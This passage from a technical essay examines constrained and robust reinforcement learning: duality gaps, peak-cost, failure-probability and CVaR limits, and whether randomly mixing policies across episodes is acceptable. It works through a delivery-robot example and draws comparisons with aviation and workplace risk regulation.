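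Ma and colleagues respond to the gap with Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), an algorithm that uses no multiplier. If the current policy violates a constraint in its worst case, RRPO adjusts the policy to reduce that violation. If the policy meets every constraint but its reward is below a target, RRPO increases the reward. If it also reaches the target, RRPO records the policy and sets the target to that policy's reward. In the printed listing, this last step leaves the policy unchanged, so the next iteration would record it again. The target would have to be slightly higher than the recorded reward for the search to continue.

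The convergence theorem bounds both the loss of reward and the constraint violation after T iterations by a term of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the width of the uncertainty range. The second term does not shrink with more training. Ma and colleagues added this second term after a public discussion of the paper revealed an error in the original proof. They compare RRPO with a method by Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2025), which converges to the exact optimum but needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations, compared with 1/ε² for RRPO.

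In one experiment, an agent crossed a 4 by 6 grid with obstacles. During training it always moved as intended, but in the test it sometimes slipped. RRPO learned a longer and safer path, while CRPO, the non-robust method it is based on, learned the shortest path. This supports planning for the worst case, but it does not test whether the duality gap matters in practice, since neither method uses a multiplier.

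### Limits on the highest cost in an episode

A budget on total cost treats ten small harms the same as one large harm with the same total cost. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) instead limit the peak cost, the highest cost at any step of an episode. They prove that a limit on expected peak cost can produce a duality gap even when the transition probabilities are known.

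Their example has a single state and two actions. Stopping earns 4 at no cost and ends the episode. Continuing earns 8 at a cost of 0.5 and keeps the agent in that state. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing forever earns a discounted total of 80. The expected peak cost must not exceed 0.4.

Suppose the agent stops with probability p at each step. If it stops immediately, the peak is 0. Otherwise the peak is 0.5, however long it continues. The expected peak and reward are therefore

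peak: 0.5(1 − p)  and  reward: (8 − 4p) / (0.1 + 0.9p).

The limit requires p to be at least 0.2. At p = 0.2 the reward is 7.2 / 0.28 = 180/7, or about 25.7.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is a convex function of p, so its maximum is at p = 0 or p = 1. Its values at these endpoints are 80 − 0.1λ and 4 + 0.4λ, which are equal at λ = 152. The dual value is 64.8 and the duality gap is about 39.1. The printed proof has sign errors that give a multiplier of −152 when it must be non-negative, but both final values are correct.

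A stationary policy does badly here because it stops with probability 0.2 at every step, even though continuing does not raise the peak after the first time. An episode mixture avoids this by choosing once, at the start of the episode, whether to continue at every step or stop immediately. If it chooses to continue with probability 0.8 and to stop with probability 0.2, its expected peak is 0.4 and its expected reward is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8.

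Adding the highest cost so far to the state has the same effect. The peak is the sum of the increases in this running maximum, so the expected peak becomes an expected total, which an ordinary CMDP can limit. The agent would continue with probability 0.8 at the first step, then always continue once the running maximum is 0.5.

The proof of the gap does not use this accounting, and the general method only approximates it. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues calculate the peak as the larger of the current cost and the expected later peak, which can underestimate the expected peak. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the current cost is 1 and the later peak is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The expected later peak is 1, so the method gives 1. The actual peak is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so its average is 1.5.

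Their motivation is that a single large violation can be catastrophic, but a limit on the expected peak does not rule out such violations. In the example, the best stationary policy and the mixture both have a peak of 0.5 in 80% of episodes, above the stated limit of 0.4. If the limit applied to the peak of every episode, continuing would never be allowed, and the best reward would be 4.

Mixing cannot improve on that, because the highest possible peak under a mixture is the highest under any of its policies. The dual value for this stricter limit is still 64.8, which leaves a gap of 60.8 that no mixture can close. But the designer can enforce the limit without a multiplier, by preventing the agent from taking forbidden actions or entering states from which it cannot avoid them. The problem is then an ordinary one without a budget.

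Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also avoid the multiplier for the expected peak. They express reward as a non-negative loss and choose the policy with the smallest value of

max(loss / β, expected peak − limit),

with both terms taken at their worst over the uncertain dynamics. Like the Chebyshev method described earlier, this compares two terms instead of adding them, so it can select points that no multiplier selects. They prove that the selected policy earns at least as much as the best permitted one and exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided that β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε) and the loss per step is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, β must be at least 10,000.

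In one experiment, an agent balanced a pole on a cart while keeping the cart near the centre, with a peak limit of 2. With β at 25, the theorem bounds the violation by 0.04/(1 − γ), which exceeds the limit itself if γ is above 0.98. Even so, when the researchers varied gravity more widely than in training, the agent trained with varying gravity had a peak cost of zero. An agent trained by a primal-dual method under fixed gravity exceeded the limit.

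The second experiment used a simulated running robot with a limit on excess torque. All methods stayed within the limit during training. A Lagrangian method for peak costs, trained under fixed gravity, got more reward during training than the new method, which was trained under varying gravity. When gravity was changed at test time, the new method got the most reward and stayed within the limit. These results support training under varied conditions, but they do not show that the duality gap caused the other methods' failures.

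### Limits on the probability of failure

A designer may want the agent to stay in a safe region for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε. Whether the agent has failed depends on its whole path, so *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) adds a record of past failures to the state. This turns the requirement into a budget on a sum of costs.

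One added variable equals 1 until the system first leaves the safe region, and 0 from then on. A second equals 1 only at the step where the system first leaves. Over any run, the second variable sums to 1 if the system ever leaves the safe region and 0 otherwise, so its expected sum is the probability of failure.

The new variable counts each failing run once, whereas earlier methods often add up the probabilities of being outside the region at each step. They rely on Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one event happening is no more than the sum of the events' separate probabilities. If every failing run spends 20 steps outside, that sum is 20 times the true failure probability, so the agent has to be far more cautious than the limit requires.

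Because the objective discounts later steps and the failure count does not, a single occupancy measure cannot determine both totals. Cordiano and colleagues handle this by storing the current discount γᵗ as an additional state variable. In the reformulated problem, both totals are undiscounted and policies can change over time.

They then use the mixing argument described earlier to prove that the duality gap is zero. The argument applies because a mixture's failure probability is the weighted average of its policies' failure probabilities. The proof needs a policy whose failure probability is strictly below ε, but the printed condition only requires a policy that meets a looser limit than ε.

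A second, more doubtful claim by Cordiano and colleagues is that their algorithm, which solves the penalized problem and then adjusts the multiplier, converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and feasible. Suppose a robot must choose between a route that never fails and earns 4 and a route that fails 10% of the time and earns 10, with failures limited to 5%. The correct multiplier is 60, and the optimal value is 7, which the robot attains by choosing each route half of the time. Neither deterministic policy attains this value within the limit, because the first route earns only 4 and the second fails too often.

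As with routes A and C earlier, the algorithm keeps switching between the two routes even as the multiplier converges to 60, so only the average failure probability settles at 5%. The proof assumes that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge, but here they do not. If the robot observed continuous noise before choosing, a deterministic policy could be sufficient, as in the earlier atomless problems, but the theorem does not require such noise.

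A limit on the total chance of failure over an endless run is also hard to meet. If the chance of failure is one in 10,000 at every step, the total passes 5% after about 513 steps and eventually approaches 100%. The limit is attainable only if the chance of a first failure falls towards zero over time. Cordiano and colleagues show that this can happen even when disturbances are unbounded, if the controller brings the system back towards a safe point fast enough and the disturbances shrink as the system gets closer to that point.

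### Limits on the average of the worst outcomes

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a stated worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. It depends on how often large harms occur and how large they are. If an agent chooses at random between two policies that each meet a CVaR limit, the resulting CVaR can exceed that limit.

Suppose the limit applies to the worst 10% of episodes and is set at 1. Policy 1 always costs 1, so its worst-10% average is 1. Policy 2 costs 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Its worst 10% consists of 1% of episodes that cost 10 and 9% that cost 0, so the average is again 1. An equal mixture costs 10 in 0.5% of episodes and 1 in half of them. Its worst 10% is therefore made up of 0.5% that cost 10 and 9.5% that cost 1, and the average is

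(0.005 × 10 + 0.095 × 1) / 0.1 = 1.45.

Each policy meets the limit on its own, but the mixture exceeds it by 45%. Under policy 2 alone, the worst 10% of episodes includes both the rare accidents and some episodes with zero cost. In the mixture, policy 1's episodes replace those zero-cost episodes in the worst 10%.

The formula for CVaR explains why this is general. For a cost Z and a fraction β,

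CVaR = the lowest value over t of  t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / β.

For a fixed threshold t, the expression minimized to compute CVaR is an ordinary expectation, so its value for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the individual policies. The best threshold can differ between policies, but the mixture's CVaR is computed with a single threshold for all its policies, so it is at least the weighted average of their CVaRs. With uncertain transition probabilities, the worst case is a maximum over expected costs, so a mixture's worst case is at most the weighted average of its policies' worst cases.

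*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* bases its duality result on the same formula. Fixing t turns the limit into an ordinary budget on expected cost, so the duality gap is zero if Slater's condition holds. The method then searches for the best t. The paper proves that this gives the exact optimal value if Slater's condition holds for every t in some convex set that includes the best t and at least one other point. The designer does not know this set in practice, so the paper recommends searching over all possible values of t from a reasonable starting guess. It leaves open whether strong duality holds without this Slater assumption.

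The ordinary Lagrangian, which fixes the multiplier before the threshold, can have a duality gap, as a modified version of the example shows. Let policy 1 earn 4, and let policy 2 earn 10 but cause its accident with probability 0.02, which raises its worst-10% average to 2. Let the limit now be 1.5. If the agent draws policy 2 with probability w, the worst-10% average is 1 + 1.8w for any w up to about 0.92. The largest permitted w is therefore 0.278, which gives a reward of about 5.67.

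With a multiplier of 6, both policies have a Lagrangian of 7 and no mixture has a higher one. No other multiplier gives a smaller bound, so the dual value is 7 and the gap is about 1.33. More mixing cannot close the gap, because the calculation already allows every mixture of the two policies. Fixing t = 1 first removes it. The limit is then 1 + 1.8w ≤ 1.5, and a multiplier of 10/3 gives a bound of 5.67. The paper's framework assigns costs to states and actions, but the example still applies if each accident puts the agent in a costly state for the rest of the run and the discount factor is close to 1.

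The paper also takes the tail over individual steps, weighted by the occupancy measure, not over total episode costs. The ten-step trip from the previous section shows the difference. In each procedure below, the robot takes the risky street, which has a cost of 0.1, at half the steps on average.

| Procedure | Average over the worst 10% of steps | Average over the worst 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
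| Draw "all safe" or "all risky" once per episode | 0.1 | 1 |
| Draw safe or risky at each step | 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Take five safe streets, then five risky ones | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A per-step limit cannot distinguish these procedures, so a designer who worries about harm accumulating within one episode needs a tail limit on episode totals, which the duality result does not cover.

In the paper's navigation experiments, agents trained with the per-step limit had no violations over their last ten episodes in any of four tasks. Unconstrained agents had average costs between 38 and 207. With the limit, reward fell from about 24 to 3 in one task but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in another. These results show that the method can enforce a strict limit, but not how close its policies come to the best reward available within that limit.

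### How each limit responds to mixing

The table covers a fixed set of policies and the episode mixtures of them. The last column shows whether allowing every such mixture guarantees a concave frontier. The objective is expected reward, except in the second row, where it is worst-case expected reward.

| Limit on | Mixture's value compared with the weighted average | Do policies that meet the limit still meet it when mixed? | Does mixing make the frontier concave? |
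|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost, known transition probabilities | Equal | Yes | Yes |
| Worst-case expected cost, uncertain transition probabilities | Equal or lower | Yes | Yes |
| Expected peak cost | Equal | Yes | Yes |
| Peak cost in every episode | Equal to the highest of the policies' peaks | Yes | No |
| Probability of failure | Equal | Yes | Yes |
| Average over the worst outcomes (CVaR) | Equal or higher | Not always | Not always |

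## Whether mixing across episodes is acceptable where failures cause harm

An operator who draws route A or route C with equal probability before each delivery meets a budget of 0.5 on expected harm. When the draw gives route C, the operator knows that this delivery has an expected harm of 1, twice the budget, and sends the robot anyway. People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether the operator has kept to its limit.

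Suppose a mixture draws policy πᵢ with probability wᵢ. The operator could apply the budget at either of two moments:

before the draw: Σ wᵢ C(πᵢ) ≤ b

after the draw: C(πᵢ) ≤ b for every policy with wᵢ > 0.

A CMDP imposes only the limit before the draw. Under the limit after the draw, mixing gains nothing. If every policy in the mixture meets the budget, none earns more than the best single permitted policy, so neither does their average. A mixture that beats the best single permitted policy therefore always includes a policy that exceeds the budget.

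Even a limit applied after the draw constrains an average, because route C's cost of 1 is an average over traffic, weather and luck. Suppose route B has an expected harm of 0.2 in daylight and 0.8 after dark, and half of the deliveries take place at each time. A robot that always takes route B then also exceeds 0.5 on half of its deliveries, the ones after dark, and its operator can see when it is dark. Every expected-cost limit averages over something, so the two sides disagree about whether it may average over facts the operator knows before the robot sets out.

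### What refusing to mix costs

Suppose the budget is meant to limit total harm over a year of similar deliveries. The table compares route B with three mixtures of A and C over 1,000 deliveries.

| Rule | Expected reward | Expected harm | Expected number of deliveries above the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always route B | 6,000 | 500 | 0 |
| Route C with probability 1/3 | 6,000 | 333 | 333 |
| Route C with probability 0.4 | 6,400 | 400 | 400 |
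| Route C with probability 1/2 | 7,000 | 500 | 500 |

The equal mixture earns 1,000 more than route B at the same expected harm. Mixing can also reduce expected harm. Using route C for a third of deliveries gives the same reward as route B and lowers expected harm by 167. Using it for 40% gives a higher reward and lower expected harm than route B.

Someone who insists on route B therefore has to explain why keeping every delivery within 0.5 is worth 167 extra units of harm, or 167 more injuries if one unit is a minor injury. Refusing to mix does even more harm if the reward also protects people, for instance because the parcels contain medicine.

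This argument assumes that harms simply add up. Where they do not, the peak and tail limits of the previous section are more suitable.

### Who is on route C

One objection to mixing is that the people near a risky delivery bear all of its risk, and a safe delivery elsewhere does not make them safer. A defender of mixing can reply that everyone faced the same chance of a risky delivery before the draw.

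The reply works for someone who rides along with the robot on every route, such as a technician. Suppose one unit of harm is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the technician is injured. On route B, the chance is 1 in 20,000 per delivery. Under the equal mixture, it is 1 in 10,000 half of the time and zero otherwise, which also averages 1 in 20,000. Before the draw, the technician has no reason to prefer either rule for their own safety. If the draw picks route C, the technician faces the 1 in 10,000 chance and has a reason to get out.

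Passers-by are exposed only to deliveries on the streets they use. Suppose that 500 people regularly use the streets on route B and 100 use those on route C. If 1,000 deliveries all take route B, they cause 500 units of harm, an average of 1 per person. Under the equal mixture, the same total falls on the 100 people on route C, an average of 5 each. More draws would not spread the harm to anyone else, because each draw chooses only the route, and the same people use route C every time.

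### Reproducing and explaining an incident

Rozada and colleagues write that taking random actions is "often prohibitive in practice, especially in safety-critical domains", citing three earlier papers. Random actions also make accidents harder to investigate. If a robot draws its action at random at every step, an investigator who reruns the trip may never see the same sequence again.

An episode mixture largely avoids this problem. The operator can log the one draw made before each episode, and an investigator can then rerun the policy that draw selected. If that policy is deterministic, the rerun is as reliable as it would be without mixing. Engineers can also test each policy separately before deployment.

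A log is less useful for justifying what happened. If the robot injures someone on route C, the operator can show that the draw selected it, but the injured person can point out that route B was available and within the budget. The relevant decision was the choice of probabilities, so the log should also record who chose them and why.

### Too few draws and shared faults

The earlier calculations for a limited number of deliveries assumed that each delivery's route was drawn independently. Suppose instead that an operator makes 1,000 deliveries a day for ten days and tosses one coin each morning to set the route for the whole fleet. The standard deviation of the average cost is then about 0.16, compared with 0.005 if each of the 10,000 deliveries had its own toss. There is a 17% chance that the fleet takes route C on at least seven of the ten days, which makes the average cost at least 0.7.

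Drawing separately for each delivery solves this problem, but it does not protect against a fault that all the robots share. If a sensor defect doubles the harm on route C, the equal mixture has an average cost of 1, however many deliveries the fleet makes. A single policy is also vulnerable, since a defect that doubles the harm on route B raises its average cost to 1. But the mixture concentrates the damage in half of its deliveries, which each have an expected harm of 2, whereas every delivery on route B has an expected harm of 1.

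### Knowingly using a policy that exceeds the budget

An operator who may not send every robot along route C can still send half of them that way under a mixture. Critics may see this as a way around the rule. Defenders can reply that the operator of route B also foresees harm without wanting it, about 500 units in 1,000 deliveries.

They differ in the choice each makes on a particular delivery. When the operator draws route C, they pass over a route that meets the budget. This breaks no rule if the budget caps a total, such as a factory's yearly emissions. But if the limit is a protection owed to each person near the robot, safe deliveries elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it on this one.

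Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study both kinds of limit, applied to single actions. In their main setting, the agent's action must cost at most τ at every step, with high probability. In a second setting, the agent may randomize, and only the expected cost of its action must be at most τ. With τ = 0.5, an action that costs 0.8 breaks the strict limit, but a randomizing agent may choose it half of the time if the alternative costs 0.2. Amani and colleagues call the expected-cost limit a "milder definition" of the safety constraint, though they say that randomized policies might be desirable in practice.

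The milder definition makes learning easier to analyse. Under the strict limit, the proof relies on the assumption that there is a range of intermediate actions between a known safe action and each of the others, so that the agent can move gradually towards actions it is unsure about. Under the milder definition, the agent can create these intermediate points by randomizing between actions, so the assumption is unnecessary.

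Amani and colleagues prove that regret grows at the same rate in both settings. But each algorithm's regret is measured against the best policy under its own definition, so the result does not show that the two are equally rewarding or safe. They also state that the randomized algorithm never violates its constraint, but the constraint applies to the expected cost, so the agent may still draw the action that costs 0.8.

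### Average and specific risk in aviation

Aircraft regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. An airliner can meet a limit on average risk even if a few of its flights are far more dangerous than the rest. *Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee; Transport Airplane and Engine Issue Area* (2006), a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines specific risk as the risk to an airplane under certain conditions, as distinct from average risk. Its example is a latent failure, a fault that nobody detects when it occurs. For instance, a backup lock might break and go unnoticed until the main lock also fails.

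Earlier working groups had given the agency inconsistent advice on specific risk, so the notice set up a new group to develop a common approach. The resulting rule for large passenger and cargo airplanes, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), adds limits on specific risk to the traditional limit on average risk.

The average limit covers catastrophic failures, which kill several people and usually destroy the airplane. Their probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause one. For a catastrophe that requires two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that:

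- it is impractical to make the system tolerate more faults;
- once any one latent failure exists, the remaining probability of catastrophe is on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less;
- the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with a given active failure add up to at most 1 in 1,000.

The four designs below show how these limits work together. All have the same average risk, roughly the product of the first two columns.

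| Probability that the latent failure is present | Probability of catastrophe per flight hour if it is | Average probability per flight hour | Result under the specific limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁹ | Fails, because the affected flights are too dangerous |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes both numerical limits |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ | Passes both numerical limits |
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | Fails, because the latent failure is too common |

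A limit on average risk alone would accept all four. The first design resembles a mixture that very rarely runs an extremely dangerous policy.

The specific limits also impose a burden, and manufacturers disputed how widely they should apply. The FAA first proposed the 1 in 1,000 limit for every significant latent failure that a manufacturer could not practically eliminate. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would be burdensome because it would apply no matter how many more failures it would take to cause a catastrophe. The FAA moved the general limit into non-binding guidance and kept the binding limit for catastrophes caused by two failures.

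### What the aviation rules would imply for a mixture

None of these documents discusses randomly drawn policies, so applying them to a mixture is an inference. The most direct implication is that the operator would have to assess each policy as if it had already been drawn, as well as checking that the average is satisfactory.

The 2024 rule uses this method for jammed flight controls. The manufacturer must assume a jam has occurred and show the airplane can still fly and land safely, except for jams just before touchdown if the design minimizes their risk. Any further failures that could prevent a safe landing must have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 or less. Applying the method to the robot means assuming the draw has picked route C, then asking whether its expected harm of 1 is acceptable.

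But the FAA does not require every flight to meet the average limit. Its limit on the risk that remains after a latent failure is 10,000 times higher. By analogy, a regulator could let some episodes exceed the average budget but cap both how far and how often they do so. Route C exceeds the budget by only a factor of two, but it does so on half of all deliveries, whereas a latent failure may be present on at most one flight in a thousand. The aviation figures do not apply to a parcel service, because they concern crashes that kill many people.

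The requirement to consider more fault tolerance suggests that the operator should first try to make mixing unnecessary. After the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004, which involved a thrust reverser, the FAA required a third lock on the reverser system, so that a catastrophe would take three failures instead of two. For the robot, the equivalent would be a better single route or a change that makes route C safer.

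A latent failure is also unintended and unknown, whereas the operator of a mixture selects the risky policy and knows when it is in use. An airplane that takes off with a known fault is a closer comparison. Under the 2024 rule, if a known fault affects the strength of the airplane's structure, the list of equipment that may be out of service must ensure that the airplane meets the structural requirements with that fault and after any later failure. When calculating the required safety margin, the manufacturer may still consider how likely the airplane is to be in this condition and any limits on how it flies. The rule therefore combines a check on the known condition with some averaging.

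The FAA makes a similar distinction for airplanes already in service. Its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a non-binding draft, has engineers calculate both fleet risk and individual risk. Fleet risk is the expected number of deaths, or a weighted number of accidents, across all affected airplanes. Individual risk is a person's chance of fatal injury per flight hour, which engineers sometimes calculate for flights with higher-than-average risk. Managers consider both when deciding whether a fault is a safety issue.

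On comparable measures, the equal mixture has the same total harm as route B but twice the risk on half of its deliveries. It therefore looks worse than route B to a regulator who uses both measures, and no different to one who uses only the total. Airline passengers also choose to fly and benefit from the flight, whereas people on route C may have neither chosen the deliveries nor benefited from them.

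### Limits on one person's yearly risk

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, considers how much risk one person faces in a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces the agency's framework to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations that defined three regions of risk. HSE extended the approach to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The consultancy Risktec gives the following figures for one person's yearly risk of death, which it says hazardous industries generally accept internationally.

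| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Burnup and Smith explain that a risk between the two levels is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator therefore can't simply let the risk rise to the highest tolerable figure. Nicholls adds that the published figures are maximums for all hazards combined, so the target for a single activity has to be lower.

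These documents do not discuss mixtures either, but we can apply their figures. Suppose one unit of harm is a 1 in 10 million chance of death for a resident who is present whenever a robot passes. With 1,000 deliveries a year, the equal mixture sends about 500 along route C, so a resident there has a yearly risk of 1 in 20,000. If the robot always takes route B, a resident there has the same yearly risk, from twice as many deliveries at half the harm each. Both risks are in the middle region, and both would exceed the public limit with more than 2,000 deliveries a year.

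A mixture can therefore meet a yearly limit even if it includes some high-risk episodes, as long as no one person is present at too many of them. An operator could reduce the highest individual risk by dividing the route C deliveries among several similar streets. With five such streets and different residents on each, the yearly risk per resident would be 1 in 100,000, but total harm would stay the same.

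The duty to reduce risk could even favour mixing. With route C on a third of deliveries, the operator earns as much as on route B, and the most exposed resident's yearly risk falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 30,000. However, the change lowers risk on some streets and raises it on others. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* covers measures that transfer risk between groups. Its example is a site that stores a hazardous substance in drums instead of in bulk, which protects people outside the site but exposes the workers who change the drums. The operator must weigh the added risk to the workers against the benefit. A switch from route B to a mixture would call for the same comparison between residents of the two routes.

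An acceptable risk to the most exposed resident would not by itself show that mixing is acceptable. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* quotes HSE's position that regulation must address both individual risks and the wider concerns of society. Public anger at an operator that deliberately sends robots along a more dangerous street could reasonably be one of those concerns.

### Randomized classifiers

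Designers of classifiers, which sort cases such as loan applications into "accept" and "reject", face a similar choice. Training under constraints can produce a randomized classifier, which may give the same applicant different answers at different times. *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) studies how closely a deterministic classifier can reproduce the averages of a randomized one.

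The simplest method is to give each applicant the more likely answer, but this can badly distort the average. If the randomized classifier accepts each of 1,000 applicants with probability 0.3, the deterministic version rejects them all. Another method uses a hash, a fixed calculation that turns an applicant's data into a number that looks random. If the numbers range from 0 to 1 and the classifier accepts applicants whose number is below 0.3, it accepts about 300 of them and always gives the same applicant the same answer. This method is less accurate when many applicants have identical data, because they all receive the same answer. Deterministic policies have the same difficulty when a single state is likely.

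Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, point out that hashing can give opposite answers to two applicants with almost identical data, because their hashes can be very different. Drawing one threshold at random and using it for everyone treats similar applicants more alike but reproduces the original averages less closely. They also develop a compromise in which similar applicants tend to share a hash.

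An operator could choose between routes A and C by hashing the parcel number. Anyone who knew the number could then check which route the robot should have taken, and a customer could not change the route by repeating a request for the same parcel. But half of the deliveries would still use route C, so the same residents would bear the harm and their exposure would be no fairer.

### Tests for a proposed mixture

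These arguments suggest five questions for anyone approving a mixture. The table applies them to the equal mixture of routes A and C.

| Question | Answer for the equal mixture |
|---|---|
| Does every policy meet a limit that applies to each episode? | No, if that limit is below 1 |
| Is exposure spread fairly? | Not if different people use the two routes |
| Are there enough independent episodes? | Yes, with thousands of deliveries and a separate draw for each |
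| Would a fixed schedule work as well? | Yes for average reward and harm, but it could change who is exposed |
| Would a slightly worse single policy be enough? | Route B earns 6 instead of 7 |

The limit for each episode may be looser than the average budget, as in aviation. If it is 0.7 and the average budget is still 0.5, route C is unavailable, even as part of a mixture. Suppose engineers find a fourth route with a harm of 0.6 and a reward of 7.4. The operator can take it with probability 5/6 and route A otherwise, for an average harm of 0.5 and an average reward of about 6.83. This recovers most of the advantage over route B, and no delivery exceeds the average budget by more than 20%. But five deliveries in six now exceed it, so the regulator has to decide whether the size of the excess matters more than how often it occurs.

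A fixed schedule sets the exact number of risky deliveries, and the operator can publish it so that people can keep away. But a schedule can coincide with people's habits. If the robot makes two deliveries a day and alternates between routes A and C, it may take the risky route, C, every afternoon. Someone who walks there each afternoon then meets every risky delivery, while someone who walks there each morning meets none. A separate random draw for each delivery gives both walkers the same expected exposure. The operator can get a similar result without randomness by changing the order from day to day.

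Whether a slightly worse single policy is enough depends on what the extra reward is for. An operator that stays on route B gives up one seventh of the mixture's reward, which may matter little for a parcel service but a lot for a service that delivers urgent medicine. If engineers could raise route B's reward to 7 without adding harm, the equal mixture would have no advantage.

If the budget applies to each delivery, the operator should choose route B, because the equal mixture exceeds the limit half of the time. If the budget applies to the yearly total, the mixture is defensible, provided that route C meets a separate limit for single deliveries and its residents do not bear an unfair share of the risk. Even then, the equal mixture is hard to justify for an ordinary parcel service, because the operator and its customers get all of the gain and total harm does not fall. Taking route C on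 40% of deliveries is easier to justify, since it reduces total harm by a fifth and still earns more than route B. It would still expose route C's residents to a risk they would not face if the robot always took route B.

### What decision-makers need to know

A report that says only "expected harm is 0.5, which meets the limit" is accurate for both route B and the equal mixture. A regulator who reads it cannot tell which one the operator plans to use. A report on a mixture should therefore give:

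- the reward, expected harm and probability of each policy in the mixture, and how uncertain the estimates are;
- the share of episodes that will run a policy above the budget, and by how much;
- who is exposed under each policy, and the yearly risk of the most exposed person;
- the number of independent draws, the chance that actual average harm will exceed the budget, and any faults that could affect many episodes at once;
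- the best single policy that meets the budget, with its reward;
- how the operator makes and records each draw, and who chose the probabilities.

For the robot, a short summary could read: "Before each delivery, the robot chooses route A or route C with equal probability. Route C has an expected harm of 1, twice the limit of 0.5, so the robot meets the limit only on average. Always taking route B would keep every delivery within the limit and earn 6 instead of 7."

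Any chart of the frontier should also distinguish single policies from mixtures, for example by plotting the three routes as points and the mixtures of A and C as a dashed line. If the report includes the multiplier of 6, it should add that this value is valid only if the operator may mix.
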